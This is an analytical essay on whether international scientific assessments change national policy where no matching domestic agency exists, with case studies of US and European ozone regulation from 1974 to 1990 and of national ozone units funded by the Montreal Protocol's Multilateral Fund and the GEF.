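# Do International Scientific Assessments Change National Policy Without a Matching Domestic Agency?

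## The question and how an answer could be tested

An international scientific assessment is a report in which experts from many countries judge the state of knowledge on a subject for governments. Governments have commissioned such reports on the ozone layer, the climate, biodiversity and, most recently, artificial intelligence. They pay for the reports, nominate many of the authors and often argue over the final wording, presumably because they expect the findings to help them make policy at home. It is much less clear whether the findings help in a country where no public body has the job of turning them into advice, rules or programmes.

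When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a report, member governments should already know its main findings, because their delegates had a seat in the session that approved the summary. According to the IPCC's *Focal Points* page, every member government also has a national focal point, meaning the official or office that a government names as its contact for an international panel. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), the focal point keeps a list of national experts who could help with the Panel's work and gathers comments on drafts from across the ministries. Both tasks are part of producing the report, not using it. If a chapter on coastal flooding implies that a country's building codes are out of date, the IPCC's rules don't specify who should work that out or put a proposal to a minister. That depends on how the government has organised itself.

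The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) goes a little further. Its manual for focal points (IPBES, 2021) suggests that they "may encourage and facilitate" the use of finished reports, for instance by commissioning translations or writing national policy briefs. This is optional, and IPBES helps only where its resources allow. *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030*, an external review by Stott, Tshidada and colleagues (2025), found that some focal points have strong institutions behind them while others have the interest but not the means. It also found that national users may lack the trained staff to work out what a global finding means for their own country. The review rests on 195 survey responses and the views of more than 110 people, most of them close to IPBES, so it is good evidence of where insiders think the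 process is weakest, but it doesn't show how much that weakness reduces the effect on policy.

### How governments commission and approve the reports

The IPCC's member governments, meeting as the Panel, decide whether to prepare a report and agree its outline, schedule and budget. An elected bureau then picks the authors, largely from lists that governments and observer organisations submit. Experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments comment once more on the summary for policymakers, the short version for officials. Delegates then go through that summary line by line, with the scientists in the room, until they agree. The IPCC (2024) calls this "approval". The long chapters get only "acceptance", which means that governments regard them as comprehensive, objective and balanced without having debated each line. Government control can delay the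 work. At the Panel's sixty-third session, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported, governments again failed to agree a timetable for the next reports. Some wanted them in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, and others wanted longer to read the drafts.

Ninety-four governments founded IPBES in 2012, using the IPCC as a model. Governments and biodiversity treaty bodies submit requests, and the Plenary of member states chooses among them. Independent experts write the assessments without pay, according to the IPBES guide to assessments. The Plenary approves the summary line by line and accepts the chapters.

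The ozone panels work differently because governments set them up under a treaty that already restricted chemicals. Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on substances that deplete the ozone layer, obliges its parties to reassess their control measures at least every four years and to convene expert panels to help. Three panels now cover the science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The parties set the questions, and the Ozone Secretariat's original *Terms of reference for the panels* fixed the length of the executive summary at ten pages, in a style policy makers could follow. But delegates do not negotiate the wording. In the science panel, the lead authors, co-chairs and invited reviewers agree the key messages among themselves at a review meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026).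 Members of the technology panel serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments, according to the Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*. The tenth round of assessments is due at the end of 2026, and the parties will review it in 2027. An ozone report therefore arrives when governments have a decision to make, which the IPCC's and IPBES's procedures do not guarantee in any national capital.

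### The body at the receiving end

A matching domestic agency is a standing national public body whose remit covers the assessment's subject and whose job includes turning findings into advice, rules or programmes. It can be a regulator, which makes binding rules, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does for air pollution. An advisory body, like the UK's Climate Change Committee, can only advise and report. An implementing unit is a small government office that carries out measures already agreed elsewhere; the national ozone units of developing countries are the standard example. An AI safety institute, meaning a national public body that tests advanced AI systems or advises government on their risks, whatever its official name, could be any of these, depending on its powers.

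Some advisory bodies have an extra lever, a duty to respond: a legal obligation on the government to answer their advice, usually with reasons where it refuses. A focal point has nothing of the sort. A government joins IPBES by sending a formal letter, and the same letter names the focal point, so having one costs almost nothing and proves very little. (The focal point may happen to work inside a matching agency, and then the two are easy to confuse.)

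Most countries have an environment ministry where somebody deals with climate. Whether that counts as a matching agency depends on whether that person is explicitly assigned to act on findings, and reasonable people will classify a few countries differently. The definition excludes substitute channels, meaning any other routes by which findings reach policy, such as a court, a treaty or a temporary commission.

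"Change national policy" also needs defining. Uptake, a government's use of an assessment, has four rising steps: an official document cites the assessment; ministers, legislators or officials debate it; the government adopts it in a decision, such as a law, a target or a budget line; and somebody carries out the decision. An assessment can easily reach one step without reaching the next, and citation is the easiest step to measure, which is a reason to distrust it. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) counts citations in policy documents from a database called Overton. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research alone received 3,828. But the publishers of those documents include think tanks as well as governments, and 17 of the publishers also appear in a public database of groups alleged to spread climate misinformation. A think tank may cite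 a study in order to attack it.

William Clark, Ronald Mitchell and David Cash led part of a multi-year comparison of global environmental assessments, and their opening chapter supplies most of the vocabulary for what users think of a report. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, name three judgements that users make:

- Salience: users believe the information is relevant to decisions they have to make.
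- Credibility: users believe the science is sound.
- Legitimacy: users believe the process was fair and took account of the concerns of those with a stake in it.

These are judgements by particular people, not fixed properties of a document, so officials in one country can find a report credible while officials in another distrust it.

The most useful definition of influence, from the same chapter, is that an assessment has influence if governments adopt different policies from those they would otherwise have adopted. This is hard to test because nobody can observe what the same country would have done without the report. Clark and colleagues later widened the definition to include changes in goals, beliefs and institutions, because effects on policy can be slow and indirect. The wider definition is reasonable but easier to meet, so the narrow one is better for the question of agencies.

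### Three claims that people run together

Someone who thinks domestic agencies matter may mean that an agency is necessary for policy change, that it is sufficient, or only that it makes change more likely or more lasting. Different observations would refute each claim.

If a matching agency is necessary, no country without one ever changes policy because of an assessment, so one clear counterexample would refute the claim. The country must have had no matching agency at the time, and the assessment must have helped cause the policy change rather than merely being used to justify a decision already taken. The definition of a matching agency requires a standing body with the job in its remit. Without that requirement, any body that carried the findings into policy, such as a court or a six-month royal commission, could be counted as the matching agency, and the claim could never fail. The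 claim's plausibility also depends on the step of uptake. Hardly anyone would say that a government needs an agency to cite a report, but it is much more plausible that it needs one to carry out a technical phase-out over twenty years.

If an agency is sufficient, every country that has one changes policy when an assessment gives it reason to. A single country that has an agency with the right remit and a report with clear implications, but doesn't change its policy, would also disprove this claim. A country doesn't count as a counterexample if its policy changes later, perhaps after eight years, or if its rules already match the findings.

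Most people would defend the claim that an agency makes policy change more likely, and no single case can refute it. Refuting it would require comparing otherwise similar countries with and without an agency and finding that they adopt policies at the same rate. Testing the claim that an agency makes change more lasting requires a further comparison, after governments change. *Political Strategies to Overcome Climate Policy Obstructionism* (2023) argues for this claim, saying that independent committees such as the UK's shield climate policy from the electoral cycle. The argument would fail if new governments repealed or underfunded policies backed by a committee as often as policies without one.

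### Why a simple count misleads

Comparing policy adoption rates in countries with and without a matching agency could mislead, mainly because governments that already care about a subject tend to both set up an agency and adopt the policy. The two will therefore go together even where the agency has no effect.

An invented example shows how large an effect agencies can appear to have when they have none. Of 100 countries, 50 are concerned about the problem, and 40 of those have an agency. Of the 50 unconcerned countries, 10 have one. Whether or not they have an agency, 60% of concerned countries and 10% of unconcerned countries adopt the policy. Adoption is therefore 50% among countries with an agency and 20% among those without.

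| Invented example | Countries | Adopt the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agency, concerned | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Agency, unconcerned | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| **All with an agency** | **50** | **25 (50%)** |
| No agency, concerned | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| No agency, unconcerned | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| **All without an agency** | **50** | **10 (20%)** |

Countries with an agency adopt the policy two and a half times as often as those without one, although the example assumes that agencies have no effect. The entire 30-point gap arises because concerned countries are more likely to have an agency. Of the countries with an agency, 80% are concerned, against 20% of those without, and concern raises the adoption rate by 50 points, so the gap is (0.8 − 0.2) × 50 = 30 points. It would vanish only if concerned and unconcerned countries were equally likely to have an agency, or if concern had no effect on adoption.

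If an agency did help in this invented example, adding 10 points in both groups, then 30 of the 50 countries with an agency would adopt the policy, or 60%, against the same 20% of those without one. A researcher who saw only the totals would correctly conclude that agencies help, but would estimate the effect at 40 points, four times its true size.

Even if the original table shows a strong correlation between having an agency and adopting the policy, an agency may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a report to change policy. Ten countries adopt the policy without an agency, and 25 have an agency but do not adopt it. An agency is not necessary if a report prompted even one of those ten adoptions, and it is not sufficient if a report gave even one of the 25 countries good reason to act.

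In the table, the gap disappears when concerned countries are compared only with other concerned countries, and unconcerned countries only with other unconcerned ones. In practice, researchers have no direct measure of concern, so they use stand-ins such as wealth or opinion polls. Any differences in concern that the stand-ins miss still inflate the gap.

Better statistics only partly solve this problem. *Quantifying Climate Policy Action and Its Links to Development Outcomes* (2025), a cross-country study, does not examine agencies but faces the same difficulty. It uses two-way fixed effects, which remove the influence of anything that stays constant within a country and anything that affects all countries in the same year. According to its limitations section, omitted variables and reverse causality may remain. Concern is the kind of factor this method can miss, because it rises and falls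 within a country. Governments often pass big reforms in short periods after an election or a shock, so an agency and a policy may arrive together. In Britain, the Climate Change Act 2008 created both the committee and the system of carbon budgets it advises on, so a count would record an agency and a policy but could not show which produced the other.

The way uptake is recorded may also bias the results. Stott and colleagues note that policies have many influences and that governments do not always mention IPBES when they use its work. IPBES keeps a database of uses of its work and invites focal points to report entries. Focal points with staff are presumably more likely to do so, which would make the database show more uptake in well-organised countries even where actual uptake is equal.

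Case histories do not remove these problems, but they can show what a count cannot, such as whether the agency existed before the government became interested, who wrote the memo, and what happened when the minister changed. The cases have to vary in both agency and outcome, because a collection of successes with agencies would fit all three claims equally well. Clark and colleagues chose their cases to suggest propositions for others to test, so their cases did not have to vary as strictly.

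The ozone, climate, biodiversity and AI reports offer a reasonable spread of cases. The United States and the European governments faced much the same ozone science in the 1970s and 1980s with different domestic institutions. Developing countries later acquired ozone units together with a treaty obligation and grant money, so the units' own contribution is hard to isolate. The climate cases include a British adviser, an American regulator and two court cases in which judges drew on IPCC findings themselves, one against the Dutch government in its own courts and one against Switzerland at the European Court of Human Rights. The IPBES report on pollinators reached many governments at once, and the AI reports reached some governments that had an AI safety institute and some that did not. These cases are not a random sample, so the share in which policy changed cannot be used to estimate the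 share worldwide. Countries with no agency where nothing happened are the hardest to document, because a report that nobody picks up leaves few records. India comes closest to being such a case. Frank Biermann, in the same volume as Clark and colleagues, asked why global assessments had so much less influence there than in developed countries.

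## Ozone science in the United States and Europe, 1974 to 1990

In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foam because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, no natural process in the lower atmosphere removes them. Molina and Rowland reasoned that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone molecules again and again. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, which absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

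In 1974 the United States made 44% of the reported world output of CFCs and western Europe made 32%, according to *International Regime Formation*, a thesis on the ozone and climate negotiations by the political scientist Rowlands. Over the next sixteen years, officials in Washington, London and Bonn could read much the same papers, but they worked in different kinds of offices and their governments acted at different times.

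### The American aerosol ban

American consumers reacted before the federal government did. *Stratospheric Ozone* (Nangle, 1989), a legal history, describes many letters to Congress, an Oregon ban on spray cans containing CFCs and a mandatory warning label in New York. By 1977 CFCs propelled 29% of American aerosol products, down from 50% in 1974. A federal task force confirmed in 1975 that the risk to the ozone layer was plausible. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the federal government, put the most likely eventual loss of ozone at 7%.

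In May 1977, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed rules against CFCs in aerosols on the same day. The FDA used food and drug law to cover the products that accounted for about 80% of those CFCs. EPA covered the rest under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which let it restrict any chemical that posed an unreasonable risk. EPA had considered the Clean Air Act and rejected it as a poor fit, although some later accounts credit that law with the ban. Both agencies' rules took effect in late 1978.

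The rules applied only to non-essential aerosols. They did not cover refrigeration because no substitute was available and a Commerce Department study had estimated that a near-total ban could affect more than 466,000 workers in that industry alone. Aerosol makers could switch to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than CFCs. Rowlands cites an estimate that the switch saved the American economy $165 million in 1983. EPA therefore acted on the 1976 estimate only where regulation cost little.

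Every step in this sequence was American. The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) counts a 1982 World Meteorological Organization report as the first international ozone assessment, four years after the ban. A United Nations committee was producing its own estimates by 1979, but that was also after the ban. So the first national controls can't be evidence that international assessments change policy. They show that a regulator with legal powers could act on a national review within two years, and that a country with its own scientists and regulator may not need an international report.

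Sweden and Norway followed with aerosol bans in 1979 and Canada in 1980. All three were small producers, and Rowlands speculates that their officials weighed costs and benefits much as the Americans had.

### Britain and the European Community hold back

Britain's Department of the Environment published its own review of the science in 1976, through a pollution unit. The subject was within the ministry's remit, so Britain had a matching agency on a generous reading of the definition. Yet Rowlands records that the responsible minister, Denis Howell, had warned in 1975 that banning CFC aerosols might seriously hurt Britain's trade balance. British CFC exports were worth £70 million that year. Government-sponsored research in Europe also emphasized the uncertainties more than the American reviews did.

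Rowlands gives several reasons why controls looked more expensive in Europe. In 1976 aerosols accounted for 73% of sales of the two main CFCs in the European Community, against 48% in the United States. European firms exported a larger share of their output. Their factories ran at about two-thirds of capacity, so production cuts would have made them unprofitable sooner. British and French officials also suspected that American interest in ozone was a pretext for sabotaging Concorde, their supersonic airliner, which had won only limited landing rights in the United States.

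The European Commission proposed in 1977 that member states hold CFC production at 1975 levels. West Germany, a large producer, wanted strong rules, but the Community adopted nothing until 1980. Its members then agreed to cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by 30% from 1976 levels and to add no new production capacity. Because a third of existing capacity was idle, production could still grow substantially.

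In the 1970s, a standing British ministry reviewed the evidence on ozone and the government decided to wait. Having a domestic agency is therefore not always enough to change policy.

### EPA stops, and a lawsuit restarts it

The United States soon became a second counterexample. Congress had amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to give EPA explicit power to regulate anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm people by damaging the ozone layer, without having to show that harm had occurred. In October 1980 the agency announced a plan to freeze emissions from refrigeration, foams and the other remaining uses, but it never finished the rule. In 1983, under the Reagan administration, EPA told Congress that large gaps remained in the science and that it had no immediate plans to regulate further, although its legal powers had not changed. Scientific concern had eased in the early 1980s,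 as Rowlands notes, so politics was probably not the only reason.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, then sued. It argued that the 1980 notice amounted to an official finding of danger, and that the Clean Air Act required EPA to regulate once it had made such a finding. In the settlement, EPA agreed to publish, by May 1987, either proposed rules or its reasons for not proposing any. This came close to a duty to respond, with a deadline that a court could enforce. In 1986 the agency announced a plan for research and international talks, and its head, Lee Thomas, said it would not wait for proof that depletion was under way.

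Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, credits a petition by the lawyer Alan Miller with forcing that plan. Miller advised on the paper, so its claim calls for some caution, but Nangle also treats legal pressure as the cause. The pressure worked because Congress had given a named agency a specific job, and the agency mattered here less for interpreting the science than because it could be sued.

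### The 1985 assessment, the ozone hole and Montreal

In 1984 the American space agency NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began a much larger review with the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations Environment Programme and several European bodies. About 150 scientists worked on it for more than a year, according to the chief American negotiator's Senate testimony (Benedick 2005, in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* ran to three volumes and nearly 1,100 pages, with no executive summary. Britain's Department of the Environment and West Germany's Federal Environment Agency were among the sponsors, so both governments had a stake in the findings before publication.

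The case for controls was still theoretical and depended on whether production would keep growing. According to Benedick, thirty years of measurements showed no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years if emissions stayed constant.

In May 1985, the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over its station at Halley Bay was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. NASA confirmed the loss from satellite data within months. Its computers had been rejecting such low readings as errors. No model had predicted the hole, and scientists could not yet say what caused it. Negotiators therefore left it off the agenda, and Benedick stresses that most scientists regarded it as an anomaly during the talks. Grundmann, in *The role of expertise in governance processes*, thinks that it influenced the negotiators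 anyway. That seems likely, since it was the most alarming measurement in the field. But although a British public body had made the discovery, Britain kept resisting deep cuts until 1988.

The framework treaty signed in Vienna in 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research but contained no controls. When they began negotiating controls in late 1986, the United States proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%, and the European Community opposed long-term cuts. Benedick, who negotiated against the Community, says its position rested largely on data from a few manufacturers, and that his team once came across an official Community instruction on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. His role may have biased his account, but the letterhead is a fairly specific detail, which makes that part more credible.

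The European position softened in 1987, partly because West Germany was by then working towards eliminating CFCs by 2000. It also helped that the Community's positions were drafted by a small committee of the previous, current and next holders of its rotating chair, which for a time had no British member. According to Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, that committee could support stricter controls, although Britain could still block them in the full committee. On 16 September 1987 twenty-four nations signed the Montreal Protocol, which called for halving the production and consumption of CFCs and freezing the consumption of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

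### From Montreal to London

In October 1987, after the treaty, the West German parliament set up the best-known German body, an inquiry commission of eleven legislators and nine experts with a mandate covering both ozone and climate. The commission took evidence, held monthly press conferences and recommended a drastic reduction in ozone-depleting substances, but its recommendations were not binding. It finished its work in 1994 and counts as a substitute channel because it was temporary. West Germany had wanted stronger rules since the late 1970s and was already planning a phase-out in May 1987, so the commission could not have caused either position. Britain's Stratospheric Ozone Review Group, a panel of scientists that could advise but not regulate, published its first report in 1987 and its second in 1988.

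In March 1988 NASA and NOAA released the findings of the Ozone Trends Panel, an international review of all the earlier measurements. Ozone over the populated northern hemisphere had fallen by a small but significant amount between 1969 and 1986, and the panel attributed both this loss and the Antarctic hole to CFCs and halons. The models behind the Montreal cuts had predicted neither the northern loss nor the hole. In September 1988 the head of EPA called for a total ban. By October British newspapers were reporting that Margaret Thatcher's government planned a "green bill", and in March 1989 the European Community agreed to end its use of the chemicals. In London in June 1990, ninety-three countries agreed on a ban and a fund to help poorer countries comply.

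| | United States | Britain | West Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who read the science | EPA, with reviews by the National Academy of Sciences | Department of the Environment, later joined by the ozone review group | Federal Environment Agency, later joined by the inquiry commission |
| Powers | EPA could make binding rules | Ministers decided; the review group could only report | The commission could only recommend |
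| First controls | Aerosol ban, 1978 | Community limits, 1980 | Community limits, 1980 |
| Support for deep cuts | 1986 | Late 1988 | By May 1987 |
| Likely causes | Lawsuit, 1985 assessment, ozone hole, change in industry's position | Trends Panel, possibly the review group | Long-standing domestic support, ozone hole |

Britain's change of policy is the hardest to attribute. The Trends Panel's report and the review group's second report both appeared in 1988, so the dates can't show whether the change came from the international report or from the national body that interpreted it for ministers. The United States, which had a strong regulator, moved first on aerosols and again in 1986. But evidence of actual damage brought all three governments to the same position within about a year, whatever sort of domestic body they had.

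### Why the treaty happened

Haas credits what he calls an epistemic community, a network of atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials who shared a view of the problem and pushed for controls. His evidence includes more than thirty-five interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi. He argues that the network's main achievement was winning over the United States and DuPont, the largest producer, which changed the situation for every other government and firm. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the members Haas identified. The Americans included senior State Department officials and NASA scientists, while the German and British members were a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry and the head of atmospheric physics at the British Antarctic Survey. The network's stronger presence in the American government might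 explain why the United States acted before Britain. Haas's theory requires sympathetic people in government posts, though not necessarily in a matching agency, since the State Department's remit was diplomacy.

Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone negotiations, attributes more influence to the assessments. The National Research Council cites his work and Benedick's for its judgement that the 1985 assessment was essential to breaking ten years of deadlock. Small panels had written the earlier reviews, and the American and British panels included only their own nationals. None of these reviews was credible enough abroad to support a treaty. The 1985 assessment involved most of the leading researchers and many of the governments that would have to negotiate. This explanation does not require a domestic agency, at least up to the signing of the treaty.

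The American review of 1976 changed policy inside the United States, but the early national reviews lacked influence over foreign governments, which an international assessment could supply. Britain does not fit this theory well, because it helped to sponsor the 1985 assessment and then resisted its implications until 1988. The ozone hole also became public while the assessment was under way, so it is impossible to know how governments would have acted in 1986 without that discovery.

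Parson (1997), in *International Environmental Negotiations*, reviews Karen Litfin's book *Ozone Discourses*, which grew out of research meant to test Haas's theory on the ozone case. Her evidence did not fit the theory. The scientists did not fully agree, and their results implied no particular policy without added assumptions, above all about how fast CFC production would grow. In her account, the decisive step came in 1986, when the debate turned to the consequences of long-term growth. After 1987 negotiators increasingly compared policies by how much chlorine they would put into the stratosphere, which was easier to agree on than the resulting loss of ozone. She gives the main role to "knowledge brokers", technically trained junior officials in government ministries who interpreted the science for negotiators and ministers.

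Of the rival explanations, Litfin's comes closest to requiring a domestic agency. Someone in government has to be able to read a thousand-page assessment and turn it into a policy position, and a matching agency employs people to do that. Parson praises her detail but objects that she neither proposes a specific alternative hypothesis nor systematically examines other causes. Her book is therefore stronger evidence that these officials were active than that they were necessary.

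The remaining explanation is economic and technological. Rowlands argues that any such treaty requires tolerable domestic costs, and the aerosol ban supports him, since EPA regulated the uses that had cheap substitutes and left the others alone. Falkner (2005) argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that firms played a central role because they controlled the technology, though he sees some truth in the usual account, in which governments set standards and firms respond with new technology. DuPont promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop production if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard. It dropped its opposition to international controls in 1986.

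Cost alone does not explain why West Germany asked for stricter rules than Britain did, since one of Europe's main producers, Hoechst, was West German. Nor does it explain why DuPont changed its position when it did. Grundmann thinks the ozone hole convinced the company. But by 1986 EPA was also under a settlement that could lead to American rules, and a firm that expects regulation at home has reason to want its foreign competitors under the same rules. If that was part of DuPont's calculation, EPA helped bring about the treaty by being likely to act. The dates fit this reading but do not prove it, because DuPont learned of the hole and the legal deadline within about a year of each other.

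## National ozone units in developing and transition countries

Governments have paid for a national ozone unit, a small office inside a ministry that acts on international findings, in almost every developing country. The money comes from the fund they agreed on in London in 1990. For climate, biodiversity and AI, each government decides whether to set up such a body. National ozone units are therefore the closest thing to a planned trial of matching domestic agencies, though they were not set up as one.

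National ozone units grew out of a dispute over money. The 1987 Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to give up ozone-depleting chemicals but little help with the cost. Kelly's (2004) evaluation for the World Bank, *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, describes how China and India led the demand that rich countries pay all of the extra cost. The parties' first list of costs the Fund could cover still left out building institutions, but the Fund's governing committee decided to fund them.

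### How the Fund pays for a unit

The Multilateral Fund serves countries that use less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person per year. An Executive Committee of seven developed and seven developing countries runs it. Every three years all the parties to the treaty set its budget, and according to the Multilateral Fund they start from an estimate of developing countries' needs by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, one of the three ozone panels. Most climate and biodiversity assessments are not used this directly.

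A government that wants help works with one of the agencies that carry out the Fund's projects: the World Bank, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the UN Development Programme (UNDP) or the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). Together they write a country programme, a plan for ending the use of ozone-depleting chemicals that includes the laws the government intends to pass. In principle, the Fund does not pay for factory conversions until it has this plan. A separate institutional-strengthening grant supports the ozone unit, and the government must apply to renew it every few years. In 2001 the Fund began to link payments to compliance with the treaty's limits and increased its funding for the units.

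By June 2026 the Multilateral Fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, worth about $4.5 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The Fund counts 510,094 ODP tonnes of production and consumption ended since 1991. An ODP tonne is a tonne adjusted for how much ozone the chemical destroys compared with CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs. Countries that use little of these chemicals received about $350 million and larger users about $3.7 billion, presumably because larger users have factories to convert.

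UNEP also helps the units in kind, through training courses and regional networks where ozone officers share experience. According to its *Who we are*, UNEP has 147 client countries, from Niue to China. Most staff of its Compliance Assistance Programme work in regional offices and deal with the units day to day.

### What a unit does

The treaty limits each country's consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes none of the chemicals can therefore meet its limit at the border, and most of a unit's work follows from that. In a guide for new ozone officers, UNEP (2005) sets out the job roughly like this:

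1. Find out who imports, sells and uses the chemicals, and check the traders' figures against those from customs.
2. Get a licensing system into law, so that nobody can import without a licence, and divide the permitted amount into quotas.
3. Train customs officers to enforce the licences.
4. Help firms to switch to other substances, and train repair technicians to recycle the gas in old equipment.
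5. Report the year's figures to the Ozone Secretariat and to the Fund.
6. If the country has exceeded its limit, write to the treaty's Implementation Committee with the reasons and a realistic plan for getting back under it.
7. Apply for the next grant in time.

A national ozone unit usually has to persuade others to make the rules. If decisions stall, UNEP advises the ozone officer to approach the right people and to ask UN officials to speak to the country's senior officials. A national focal point for the IPCC has no comparable outside help. UNEP also acknowledges in its guide that most ozone offices are short of staff.

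Pakistan joined the Protocol in 1992 and set up its unit in 1996, inside what is now the Ministry of Climate Change and Environmental Coordination. UNDP's *Institutional Strengthening (IS) of National Ozone Unit* lists eleven completed grant phases and a twelfth running from April 2024 to March 2027. The twelfth is worth $594,748, or a little under $200,000 a year, according to UNDP Pakistan's *Institutional Strengthening of National Ozone Unit for the Implementation of Montreal Protocol* (2025). With this funding, the unit prepares import rules, works with the industries that still use the chemicals, files the data reports and runs public campaigns.

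Pakistan's limits now apply mainly to HCFCs, the weaker ozone-destroying chemicals that replaced many CFCs. It cut them by 10% by 2015, 50% by 2020 and 67.5% by 2025, and aims to finish phasing them out at the end of 2030. These figures come from the agency that manages the unit's grant, which also credits the grant with keeping Pakistan compliant. The figures are probably right, but they can't isolate the unit's contribution, because Pakistan was subject to the treaty's deadlines and could draw on the Fund throughout. The years from 1992 to 1996, when Pakistan was in the treaty without a unit, can't serve as a baseline because they fell inside the grace period.

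National ozone units funded by renewable three-year grants may not all count as standing bodies. Pakistan's has lasted thirty years, so it reasonably does, but in some other countries the grants arrived late or stopped.

### What the evaluators measured

Kelly's study was one of 26 evaluations of global programmes by the World Bank's evaluation department. It drew on documents, interviews and attendance at an Executive Committee meeting in April 2003. By then the Fund had approved $1.48 billion for some 4,300 projects and activities in 134 countries. The Bank's projects and activities had ended more than 122,100 ODP tonnes of use with about 40% of the money. Kelly credits a narrow goal, clear targets and decisions that drew on regular scientific and technical advice. However, the Fund had no programme-wide monitoring system until 1997 and was slow to plan for small firms. The study focuses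 on the Fund and the Bank's part in it, so it treats the units as one factor among several.

Fifteen years later MOPAN, a network of 19 governments that assesses the international organisations they finance, examined the Fund's work from 2017 to mid-2019. MOPAN's *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020) draws on 64 documents, interviews with staff of the Fund and its four agencies, and a survey of partners in 26 countries. Its assessors concluded that the Fund had met, or was on track to meet, the vast majority of its targets, and that its partnerships with ozone units were key to this. But they also found that the Fund monitors institutional strengthening less well than it monitors investment projects, and that its programme proposals don't explicitly analyse whether the national partner has the capacity to do the work. The judgement that units are key therefore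 depends heavily on the opinion of people inside the system. (The report's peer reviewer, Ansgar Eussner, had been the Fund's own senior monitoring and evaluation officer in 2003.)

The former communist countries provide better evidence because their ozone units and funding varied. The treaty classed these countries as developed, so they had the earlier deadlines and could not get money from the Multilateral Fund. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a separate international fund for environmental projects, gave 18 of them about $183 million. The GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2010) compares their use of the chemicals before and after the projects. It includes in-depth studies of Kazakhstan, Russia, Ukraine and Uzbekistan, ten shorter field studies and four desk reviews. The evaluators had no control group. They used four countries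 supported by the Multilateral Fund as an outside comparison, and gaps in the data ruled out a regression over time.

A simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the GEF's effect. The 18 countries used about 304,000 ODP tonnes in 1986, about 21,000 in 1996 and 1,665 in 2007. About 94% of the fall had happened by 1996, and much of it was due to the economic collapse that followed the end of communism. The evaluators reasonably credit the GEF only with helping to remove the last 19,000 tonnes or so, and argue that its money stopped use from rising again as the economies recovered.

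### Countries without a working unit, or with late money

Nine of the 18 countries later joined the European Union. Their governments generally passed ozone laws before the GEF project or soon after it began, and kept updating them. The other nine passed laws slowly because they lacked the institutions to prepare and apply them, and their use of ozone-depleting substances stayed above the treaty's limits for many years. Several of them, including Russia and Ukraine, had no national ozone unit. Institutions in these nine countries weakened further after the projects ended.

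This is the closest the ozone record comes to comparing countries with and without a matching agency. The pattern suggests that agencies help, but EU membership can explain most of it. Countries joining the EU had to adopt its ozone rules, which go further than the Protocol, and they received extra help to comply. The GEF Evaluation Office itself gives accession much of the credit.

Russia was the only one of the 18 still making the chemicals when GEF funding began, and a special initiative helped it close nearly 29,000 ODP tonnes of production capacity. The evaluators mention the missing units when they discuss commitment after the projects, so Russia may have had some such office when the plants closed. Still, a country can close a handful of plants with money and a contract. Controlling thousands of small importers and repair shops from outside is harder, so the lack of a permanent office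 should matter more there.

Smirnov (2014), in *Terminal Evaluation of the UNEP/GEF project “Continued Institutional Strengthening Support for CEITs”*, looked at four countries that did have units: Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. (CEITs are "countries with economies in transition", the official term for the former communist states.) The GEF gave the units $835,000 in total. Smirnov, who had also worked on the 2010 evaluation, visited all four offices. The countries' combined use of ozone-depleting substances fell from 138.1 ODP tonnes in 2009, the project's first year, to 30.35 in 2012, the year after it ended, a 78% drop.

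The money arrived late. A change in UNEP's contracts and an internal reorganisation delayed the start by two years in three of the countries, and an unsettled balance from an earlier project added a third year in Azerbaijan. UNEP had planned 30 months of support, but Azerbaijan got 19 and Uzbekistan 20. Smirnov judges that this had a "very negative effect" on the units' work, yet use still fell by more than three-quarters. Either the units mattered less than Smirnov believes, or use would have fallen faster if the grants had arrived on time. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell which. The parties had also accelerated the HCFC schedule for developed countries in 2007, so the deadline alone may account for much of the drop.

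Azerbaijan had the longest funding delay and the worst record. Its government could not produce reliable figures, and the Implementation Committee took up the case. The delay alone may not explain the problem. Smirnov traces part of it to HCFC-141b, a chemical that enters the country already mixed into the ingredients for insulating foam and that nobody had properly tracked. The other three countries also received their money late but reported on time.

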